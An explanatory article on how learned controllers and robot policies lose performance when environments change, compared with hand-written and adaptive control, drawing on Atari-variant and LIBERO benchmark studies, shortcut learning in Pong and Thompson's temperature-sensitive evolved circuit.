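# Reusing learned controllers in changed environments, compared with hand-written code

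## What does it mean to reuse a controller in a changed environment?

A controller is a rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. A thermostat is a simple controller that reads the temperature and switches the boiler on or off. Software controllers steer self-driving cars, pick the sending rate of video calls and move the legs of walking robots. Engineers can write the rule by hand or let a computer learn it from experience. Machine-learning researchers call a controller a policy.

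People design, train or test a controller under a limited set of conditions, called its operating range, and eventually run it outside that range, for example on a different road or with a heavier load. Learned controllers often do badly there, and many people say that hand-written code copes better. This can mean either that the old code still works or that somebody fixed it quickly, and each claim needs its own evidence.

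### What an environment consists of

The environment is everything the controller acts on. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, uses the example of a mobile robot that has to stop at a docking station. Its state is its distance p from the station and its velocity v, and its action is an acceleration a, up to some limit. A transition rule determines the next state: over a time step of length h, the position changes by h·v and the velocity by h·a, plus a little noise in each. The reward at each step is minus a weighted sum of p², v² and a², so the robot scores best by sitting still at the dock after using little acceleration to get there. The starting states are the positions and velocities from which a run may begin. Together these parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a control problem.

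The state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the next step, and a raw sensor reading often doesn't. For example, a single camera image shows where a pedestrian is but not how fast she is walking. It is therefore useful to distinguish the state from the observation, which is what the controller receives. The controller also works in a closed loop, meaning that its actions affect what it observes next, so a small error at one step can lead to conditions that its designer never considered.

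A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions for which people built a controller and those it meets in use. Papers use the term loosely. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tie it down by writing out the probability of everything that happens in one step:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

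From left to right, the factors describe the environment's state s, the sensor's observation o, the controller's action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. A shift has occurred when at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors differs from before. For p(s), only the start of a run counts, since each later state results from the previous step. Data can look new without a shift. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce a new scene each time, but the transition rule changes only if they start jumping two cells. The action factor also covers cases where the same controller runs differently, for instance because an engineer has rounded a network's weights to fit a cheaper chip.

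### What can change

Five kinds of change come up again and again.

- The observations can change. At dusk the same road looks different through the same camera.
- The world can respond differently. On ice, the same pressure on the brake slows the car less.
- The task can change, as when the passenger names another destination.
- The problem can grow. A van that had five addresses on its round now has fifty.
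- Other people can behave differently. Drivers in the next city may not give way at junctions.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use driving as an example. They assign weather and light to the observations, the road surface to the transition rule, the journey to the reward and the location to the starting states. The formula has no separate factor for size or other people. More addresses mean a larger state, and a network with one input per address has no inputs for the extra ones. Other drivers can count mathematically as part of the transition rule, as Kirk and colleagues note, though the methods for dealing with them tend to be quite different. For robots, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention changes such as a replaced camera,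 a worn motor and a heavier object in the gripper.

It also matters how much the new environment differs from the training environment. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They varied the strength of the push and the length and mass of the pole. In their experiments, extrapolation (testing on values outside the training range) was harder than interpolation (testing on values like those in training). Kirk and colleagues add a case in between, where each value is familiar but the combination is new. For example, a controller trained to drive on ice by day and on dry roads by night might be tested on ice at night.

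A controller's performance under one kind of change is a poor guide to its performance under others, so when a paper reports that a controller generalises, it is worth checking which changes were tested. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark results with small experiments of their own and found that the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, with no method best under every change. Researchers also test some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 test environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 vary the starting state and only 19 vary the transition rule, probably because rearranging the objects in a simulator is easier than rebuilding its physics.

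### The controllers under comparison

A neural policy stores its rule as the weights of a neural network. Two common ways to find the weights are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the computer tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the weights towards actions that brought more reward. In imitation learning, the computer adjusts the weights until the network's actions match recordings of an expert. Either way, the heavy computation happens in advance, and the controller only has to evaluate the network at run time.

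A fixed hand-written rule can be as short as a feedback law, which sets the action in proportion to the error, or as long as a rule book for changing lanes. In model predictive control (MPC), people instead write a model of the system, a goal and a set of limits. At each step the computer searches for the best sequence of actions over a short predicted future, carries out the first action, measures the result and searches again. If the goal changes, MPC can plan for the new one with no other edit. However, it needs a decent model and must finish each search before the next action is due. Lee also warns that an optimiser may favour actions that exploit an error in the model.

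Some controllers share features of both learned and hand-written ones. A programmatic policy is a short program found by a search or learning method, so it reads like hand-written code. Hybrid controllers combine a learned part with hand-written rules or a hand-written model. Lee's examples include a food-cutting robot that plans by model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model, because the interaction between the knife and the food is hard to write as equations.

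### Unchanged reuse, self-adjustment and repair

Unchanged reuse means running a controller in a new environment without editing it or training it further. Papers call this "zero-shot". Kirk and colleagues define the test by choosing some versions of an environment for training and others for testing. The score is the average reward in the test versions, and the training method gets no data from them. They made the test this strict because reinforcement learning was often too slow and too unsafe to run on the real machine, and because people who have to verify or audit a controller must repeat the check after every update.

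Self-adjustment means that a controller changes its behaviour while it runs, based on what it observes. A controller that does this can still be reused unchanged, because its stored program or weights stay the same and only its memory of the current run differs. Kirk and colleagues allow self-adjustment within a single run. Packer and colleagues distinguish robust learned controllers, which behave in one way that works tolerably across many environments, from learned controllers that adapt to the environment they are in.

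Hand-written code can also adjust itself, and control engineers have worked seriously on this since the early 1970s. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) defines an adaptive control system as one that measures its own performance, compares it with a target and changes the controller's parameters to close the gap. Gain scheduling is a simpler method that looks up the parameters in a table. Autopilots on commercial jets do this using speed and altitude. The table gives the wrong parameters if the aircraft's response at a given speed and altitude changes, because nothing in the loop checks whether the new parameters helped.

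Repair happens between uses, when a person edits the code, somebody trains the network further, or an AI system rewrites the program. Software engineers have long called much of this work adaptive maintenance. *Software Maintenance*, a chapter of the profession's standard guide, SWEBOK, defines this as modifying a product after delivery to keep it usable in a changed environment. So when people say that software adapted, they often mean that a programmer adapted it. According to the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), maintenance accounts for a major share of software's lifetime cost, whatever technology went into it.

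The saying about hand-written code is often based on an unfair comparison. A team may remember that its rule-based system survived two hardware changes, while its neural network failed as soon as somebody replaced the camera. If engineers edited the rules both times and nobody retrained the network, the team is comparing repaired code with an unrepaired network. A fair comparison would leave both unchanged, or give both the same hours and data.

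### A system small enough to work by hand

Let x be the error, the distance between where a system is and where it should be. An action u changes it according to

x′ = x + b·u

where b is how strongly the system responds. The controller pushes against the error in proportion to its size, u = −k·x. Substituting gives x′ = (1 − b·k)·x, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − b·k. The error dies away if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which is to say if b·k lies between 0 and 2.

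With b = 1 and k = 0.9, the error is multiplied by 1 − bk = 0.1 at each step, so an error of 1 shrinks to 0.1 and then 0.01. If a stronger motor raises b to 2.5 and k stays at 0.9, the factor becomes −1.25. The error then runs 1, −1.25, 1.56, −1.95, overshooting further at each step.

A controller with k = 0.9 fails under the same changes in b however k was obtained. An engineer may have typed in 0.9, and imitation learning from logs of the engineer's controller would recover the same value. Reinforcement learning in the b = 1 system, with a penalty of x² + 0.12·u² at each step, would also approach about 0.9, because that is the optimum. MPC can fail in the same way if its model still has b = 1. Lee shows that with a fixed linear model, squared costs and no constraints, replanning at every step amounts to applying one fixed gain. Real systems have many constants like b, such as masses and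 friction coefficients. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls them context parameters and notes that policies from deep reinforcement learning tend to overfit to them.

A person who knows that the designer chose k as 0.9/b can repair the hand-written controller with a single division. The new value is 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, which returns the factor to 0.1. The repair is harder for someone who finds only an unexplained 0.9 in the file. Retraining can repair the learned controller, but it takes a new round of trial and error. The same reinforcement learning in the b = 2.5 system would end near k = 0.39.

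A self-adjusting controller does the division itself. In what engineers call indirect adaptive control, as *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) describes it, the controller estimates the parameters of its model while running and then recomputes its own settings from them. Here one observed step is enough. Starting from x = 1 with the old k, the action is −0.9 and the error moves to −1.25. That is a change of −2.25, and dividing it by the action gives b = 2.5. With k reset to 0.36 the next errors are −0.125 and −0.0125. The cost is one bad step. (With noisy measurements the division is unreliable, especially when the action is small, so practical estimators pool many steps.)

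A different fixed rule would have worked without any adjustment. A designer who expected b to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 could have picked k = 0.6, which multiplies the error at each step by a factor between 0.7 and −0.5. The error then shrinks across the whole range, though at b = 1 each step leaves 0.4 of it instead of 0.1. Landau and colleagues show a similar trade-off in an oscillating system whose natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. A conventional fixed controller, tuned for the original frequency, did badly after the change. A robust fixed controller was slightly slower before the change but remained acceptable after it. Adding adaptation to the conventional controller restored the original performance after a transient, but left a high-frequency oscillation because the controller's internal model was simpler than the real system. Removing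 the oscillation required filtering the adaptation.

Estimating b helps only with changes in b. Suppose the sensor develops an offset and reads one unit too high. The estimate of b and the value of k remain correct, but the controller drives the reading to 0 and so holds the true error at −1. This error can't be detected from the readings. Landau and colleagues state the fundamental hypothesis of adaptive control, which is that for every possible value of the system's parameters, some setting of a controller with a fixed structure must be able to do the job. That hypothesis doesn't cover the offset, so somebody has to find it and subtract it.

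The claim that hand-written code copes better with change contains two questions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is which controllers still work in a new environment without modification. The second is which kind takes less work to repair when it stops working.

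## How much do learned controllers lose when the environment changes?

Researchers have measured how much performance learned controllers lose when reused without changes in video games, in simulated robots and, since 2025, in large robot models that follow written instructions. The losses are often severe. Many controllers score no better than random button presses, though some lose little and a few improve.

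Hardly any of these tests include a hand-written controller, so we can't tell from them whether one would have lost less performance under the same change.

### Why an easier game is a sharper test

Early tests mostly made the environment unfamiliar or harder. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained controllers to reach a goal past a lake of lava on a small grid, then shifted the lava by one cell. Both learning algorithms they tested did well on the first layout and failed on the second. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) moved controllers trained on Atari games to harder versions of the same games. In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues published CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels for testing.

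A lower score in a harder game is difficult to interpret, because a good human player would probably score lower too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked for changes that make a game easier. A controller that has learned to cross a busy road should still be able to cross when the traffic stops, so a drop in its score can't be explained by a harder task.

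They made the changes with HackAtari, a toolkit that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had introduced a year earlier (*HackAtari*, 2024). The source code of the Atari games is closed, so the toolkit overwrites parts of the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a motorway, one group of memory cells controls how the cars move and another holds their colours. In Pong, while the ball is heading for the learned player, the toolkit keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the ball comes back.

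Other variants remove the enemies from Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. One Space Invaders variant moves the protective shields three pixels to the right, a change that a human player may not notice.

### What happened to the scores

Blüml and colleagues tested controllers trained on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, on about 30 variants of 17 games (30 in the paper's text, 32 in its list). They ran each controller for 30 episodes per variant, with no further training. Six of the learning algorithms worked from the screen image. Four of these (DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN) learn to estimate the future score after each possible action, while the other two (PPO and IMPALA) adjust the probabilities of the actions directly.

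Raw scores can mislead, since a variant may hand out more or fewer points to everybody. The study corrects for this by subtracting what a player pressing random buttons would get:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the controller's score in the original game, R is the random player's score, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variant. A change of −100% means the controller has lost all its advantage over random play. For example, PPO made 31 crossings in the original Freeway and 7.6 with all the cars stopped, while the random player made 0 and 0.5. The change is (7.1 − 31)/31, or −77%.

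The table gives some of the scores that Blüml and colleagues report, first in the original game and then in the variant.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
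| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The same change can harm one controller much more than another. When the shields in Space Invaders were moved, PPO lost about a fifth of its advantage over random play, while DQN lost about nine tenths. The Pong result occurred because the controllers had learned to follow the opponent's paddle.

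The ranking of the controllers also depends on the change, so testing one variant can lead to the wrong conclusion about another. Stopping all the cars in Freeway lowered PPO's score and slightly raised IMPALA's. In another Freeway variant, "stop all cars edge", PPO improved to 39 crossings and IMPALA dropped to 11.

### Were the variants really easier?

The argument depends on the changes making the games easier, so the researchers also tested people online. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, which left 128. (Another passage of the paper gives 134 participants.) Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variant for 15.

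People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and by a lot in 11 of them. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant has a new maze. The averages are rough because only eight or nine people played each game, but the overall pattern is convincing evidence that most of these variants are easier for people.

The study still isn't a fair comparison between people and machines. Participants played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the controllers' weights were frozen. The participants were also weak players by the standards of the trained controllers. In the changed Pong, they lost by 12 points on average, compared with 15 for PPO after its performance collapsed.

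There is a further problem, which is that a game can be easier for people without being easier for reinforcement learning. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO controllers directly on the variants, for 10 million frames. This gives a useful reference, since it indicates what the same method can achieve when nothing has to carry over:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variant | Trained and tested on the variant |
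|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, PPO can learn the variant well, so the drop in the middle column is a failure to carry over what it learned in the original game. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. That leaves collecting fruit and reaching the joey, which PPO didn't learn to do even when it trained on the variant. The zero in Kangaroo therefore reflects a weakness of the training method as well as a failure to carry over, so it isn't the same kind of evidence as the collapse in Pong.

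### Which controllers held up better

All the controllers lost performance on average, but the results are less bleak than the paper's title. IMPALA still averaged above the human reference on the variants, although it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games from the human study.

Both results can hold because IMPALA started so far ahead in some games. In Star Gunner it scored about 167,000, against 10,250 for professional game testers, and it lost nothing when the researchers removed the mountains from the landscape. The average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of the results. No professional played the variants, so the human scores come from the original games, and "superhuman" here doesn't mean IMPALA would beat an expert at the changed game. It is unclear why IMPALA did better than the others. Blüml and colleagues credit its network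 design in one passage and its training method in another.

SCoBots had the smallest loss, about 20% overall and below 30% in 9 of the 15 games. These controllers choose actions with decision trees, which are learned sets of nested if-then rules, and they use a list of the objects on the screen instead of the pixels. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, SCoBots improved from 30 crossings to 41. Turning the boxer red did not affect their performance.

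Some of this robustness comes from the input. The object lists are based on software that reads positions from the game's memory, so a change of colour hardly affects the controller's input. People worked out which memory cell holds which position. SCoBots also started from lower scores in some games, so they had less room to fall. In the original Boxing, they scored 51 and PPO scored 99. An object list doesn't help much with a new maze. In Ms. Pac-Man, SCoBots' score fell from 3,620 to 90, below random play.

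The same group later rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in new code so that they could make changes that memory edits couldn't, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*). They trained PPO controllers on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on modified versions. The controllers did worse under most of the changes and rarely did better. In several games, changing only the objects' appearance was enough to make them do worse.

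They also caution that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. This fits the Kangaroo result. They add that a controller trained on the original emulator can't simply be moved to the rebuilt games, even though these are meant to play like the originals, because small differences in implementation or in the random numbers are enough to disrupt it. This may be more informative than the scores about how controllers handle change.

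### Heavier bodies and slippery floors

Game variants mostly differ in kind, but physical quantities such as mass can change by degrees, so researchers can plot the score against the size of the change. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* for five simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a "half-cheetah" and a humanoid. They trained ten controllers for each body with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. Then they multiplied all the masses, or all the friction coefficients, by a constant c (c = 1 in training) and ran the controllers again without further training. Changing the mass simulates different gravity or work under water, and lowering the friction simulates contacts that have gradually worn smooth.

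The controllers proved brittle. A hopper that earned a high return (total reward) at the original friction did much worse after the researchers reduced it, so a good score in training was no guarantee of a good score afterwards. To compare training methods, they summarised each curve by the area under it:

area = ∫ G(c) dc

where G(c) is the average return at scale c. This measure rewards a wide operating range as well as a high peak. Suppose that one controller earns 3,000 for c between 0.8 and 1.2 and nothing elsewhere, while another earns 2,500 for c between 0.5 and 1.5. Their areas are 1,200 and 2,500, so the second is more robust although it is worse in the training environment. Training against small deliberate disturbances increased the area for the hopper, the walker and the ant, with less satisfactory results for the other two.

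A hand-written controller has a curve of this kind too. In the worked example, the fixed rule u = −0.9·x shrinks the error as long as the system's response b stays below about 2.2, and fails beyond that. The hopper plot has no curve for a hand-written controller, so readers can't tell whether the learned controllers' range was narrow by engineering standards or the hopper is just hard to control.

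### Robot models that follow instructions

Many of the newest tests concern vision-language-action models. These are large neural policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl and place it on the stove", and output robot arm movements. Developers often report these models' success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and rates above 90% are common.

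Those rates are weak evidence of how the controllers perform in changed environments. The standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they moved the objects further, two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator. The newer π0.5 kept succeeding up to about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for where the object had been in training, even when the researchers had removed the object. It also carried out the usual task when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

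Success rates fell to 0.0%, as the paper's abstract reports, but only for some models under some changes. When objects were moved in one of the four task sets, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and model versions under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten.

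| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95 | 17 | 44 | 73 | 68 | 93 | 51 | 72 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance the most. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, or around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Some of these shifts are large, although the researchers call the changes modest. A hand-written controller that works out positions from one calibrated camera would also reach for the wrong place after such a move, until somebody recalibrated it. The failure with new starting poses is more worrying because a conventional arm controller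 would probably cope with them, since it measures its joint angles and plans from wherever the arm is.

The first two rows also indicate how much performance depends on the choice of sensors. The test moves only the outside camera, so a second camera on the wrist keeps its view of the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of these runs with the wrist camera and 17% without it.

Rewording the instructions caused only small losses, apparently because the models often ignored them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the task sets. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and models tended to continue with the original task. Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, which did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

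Results on this benchmark have since improved. The benchmark now has 10,030 test tasks, and its official rules, set out in *DIVA* (2026), allow a model to train only on the standard demonstrations. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored between 66% and 98% on each of the seven kinds of change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists overall scores of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Progress is uneven, however, and the new model in that paper succeeds in about 88% of the tasks with noisy images or reworded instructions but in 9.8% of those with a moved camera.

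*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. These included some that earlier tests left out, such as delayed commands and faulty readings of the robot's own position. It compared runs of every task with and without the disturbance, from the same starting conditions. Success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them, so the models kept roughly half to two thirds of their performance.

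The best of the seven was again π0.5, which fell from 97% to an average of 62.7% across 22 disturbances, ten of which affect the camera image. It scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 38% with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of disturbances, though the set-ups differ in other ways too.

The results for each disturbance are therefore more informative than the average. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, and the models kept only about a third of their normal success rate. They kept 78% of it when an irrelevant object was added to the table. With motion blur, one model kept 2% and another kept 69%.

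The effect of a stronger disturbance depends on both the model and the type of disturbance. As the blur increased from mild to strong, π0.5's success rate fell from 67% of its normal level to 0.5%, while that of a model called TBD-VLA stayed near 68% of normal. When readings of the robot's own position were missing, TBD-VLA kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate at the strongest setting, while π0.5 did about as well there as at the mildest.

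## Why does training produce solutions that do not carry over?

Training selects a controller by its score in the training environment, whatever the reason for that score. A controller that exploits an accident of the environment can therefore look as good as one that has learned the task. Four mechanisms account for much of the trouble that follows:

- The training data fit several different rules, and only some of those rules survive a change.
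- The solution depends on something that stayed constant throughout training.
- Small errors take the controller into situations that it never met in training.
- The controller can't tell which environment it is in, and nothing in training taught it to find out.

### Several rules can fit the same data

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so a learned player can estimate that height from either the ball itself or the opponent's paddle.

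Suppose a controller aims its own paddle at the height

aim = w1·ball + w2·opponent

and the two heights always agree in training. The aim is then (w1 + w2)·ball, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 scores perfectly. Training supplies one equation for two unknowns. Now take the weights 0.3 and 0.7, and freeze the opponent at a height of 20 while the ball arrives at 80. The controller aims at 0.3·80 + 0.7·20 = 38 and misses by 42.

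The error is always w2 times the distance between the ball and the opponent. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches about 8 pixels either side of its centre. With w2 = 0.1, the controller would aim at 74 and still return the ball, so a mild dependence on the opponent could go unnoticed even in the changed game.

In the real game, the delay keeps the two heights slightly apart, so training could in principle separate their effects. But when the gap is 5 pixels, the controller with weights 0.3 and 0.7 is off by only 3.5 pixels. It still returns the ball and loses no points, so it would gain little by relying less on the opponent.

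In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the real shortcut by examining SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

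The researchers tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the neural policies that work from the screen image dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player.

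Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects, which forces w2 to 0 in the formula and leaves w1 = 1 as the only solution. SCoBots trained with this change and some smaller simplifications of their inputs scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 without them, and could also play against the invisible opponent. An extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball also worked, but both repairs depended on a person who knew which object mattered.

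Another example besides Pong is the platform game CoinRun, in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When di Langosco and colleagues moved it, the trained controllers still ran to the end of the level.

Training doesn't always produce a controller that relies on a shortcut. Of the six algorithms that Blüml and colleagues tested on screen images, only IMPALA kept most of its score when the opponent stood still. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for training on recordings of an expert that reacts to things the learner can't see. In its Pong example, the expert kept checking the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The learned controller tracked only the ball and did about as well as the expert against the built-in opponent.

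The ambiguity lies in the data, so it also affects methods that produce readable rules. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) presents a program that watches a game and writes equations for how it works. From about 8,000 steps of human play, it correctly identified the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. It had trouble with the rule for the opponent's movement, where the equation-fitting method favoured a simpler equation than the true one. To settle such cases, the paper proposes that the program either change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes, or ask a language model which rule makes more sense.

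### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training method underspecified if it can return many solutions that do equally well on ordinary test data. They studied predictors, whose outputs don't affect their next inputs, but the same problem occurs in Pong.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from those weeks therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately.

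For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, so their early curves are the same. Later, as fewer people are left to infect, the first pair gives a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second about 36%. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D in the fitting program determined which forecast it produced.

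They found the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's standard score did not predict its score on the pixelated images, so finding the best network for those images would have required testing on them. The spread depended on the type of change. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

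A change of sensor had a similar effect. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random initial weights, varied more in accuracy on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

Learned controllers vary in this way too. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies trained under identical conditions can behave in qualitatively different ways. In its example, three training runs on the same simulated running task produced visibly different policies.

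Networks also learn some shortcuts because they improve the score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Those marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so using them improves the training score, and more training data of the same kind would only strengthen the network's reliance on them. Retraining with different seeds helps to distinguish this problem from underspecification, because the networks should all fail alike if the shortcut improves the training score, but to different degrees if training is underspecified.

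By that standard, Pong looks like a mixture. The object-list controllers did just as well without the opponent, so a high score doesn't require the shortcut. Yet five of six algorithms had large losses when the opponent stopped moving, which is more agreement than one would expect if training were equally likely to produce any of the equally good rules. Something probably makes the shortcut more likely, and the flickering ball is one possible cause.

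### What never varies becomes part of the solution

In Pong, two quantities varied together. A quantity can also stay fixed throughout training, and then a solution that works only at that value scores the same as one that also works at other values. In the small system from the first section, b was always 1 during training, so reinforcement learning settled near k = 0.9 instead of finding the more general rule k = 0.9/b, which would have scored no higher.

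The best-known case is an electronic circuit. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip, but no clock or components outside the chip. This made the task hard, because the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds each cell takes to react.

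A genetic algorithm designed the circuit, starting with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits that each specified a circuit. The computer loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone and measured how far apart the average output voltages were. The algorithm then bred the next 50 from the better circuits, with random mutations. This trial and error is much like the way reinforcement learning produces a policy, although the circuit is not a controller, since its output doesn't affect its input. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

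Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and in one case the damage was severe. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers normally try to keep such effects from changing how a circuit behaves, but the scoring did not penalize circuits that used them.

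The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's only reference for time was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

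Thompson also moved the design to another part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, much less than the story's reputation suggests. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect at the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. At five seconds per test, those generations would have taken about seven hours. In later work the circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

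The circuit did carry over to new frequencies. It was tested on only two during evolution, but it gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every one below 1.6 kHz. He also thought that the freedom to exploit physical detail probably made the circuit smaller than a human design for the same task. Specialisation can make a solution good where it was trained, and this may also be true of controllers that learn to drive very fast on one racetrack.

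As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the conditions that had been constant. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score poorly on the others. This can work only for conditions that somebody thinks to vary, and he cautioned that no test could include every combination.

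### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A network can learn to steer from recordings of a good driver, but if the driver kept to the middle of the lane, the recordings hardly show what to do half a metre to the left. When the network makes a small error and the car drifts, the view becomes less like the recordings, and the next error is likely to be larger. This can happen even in the original environment. A change such as a stronger crosswind makes it more likely by pushing the car off the recorded path sooner.

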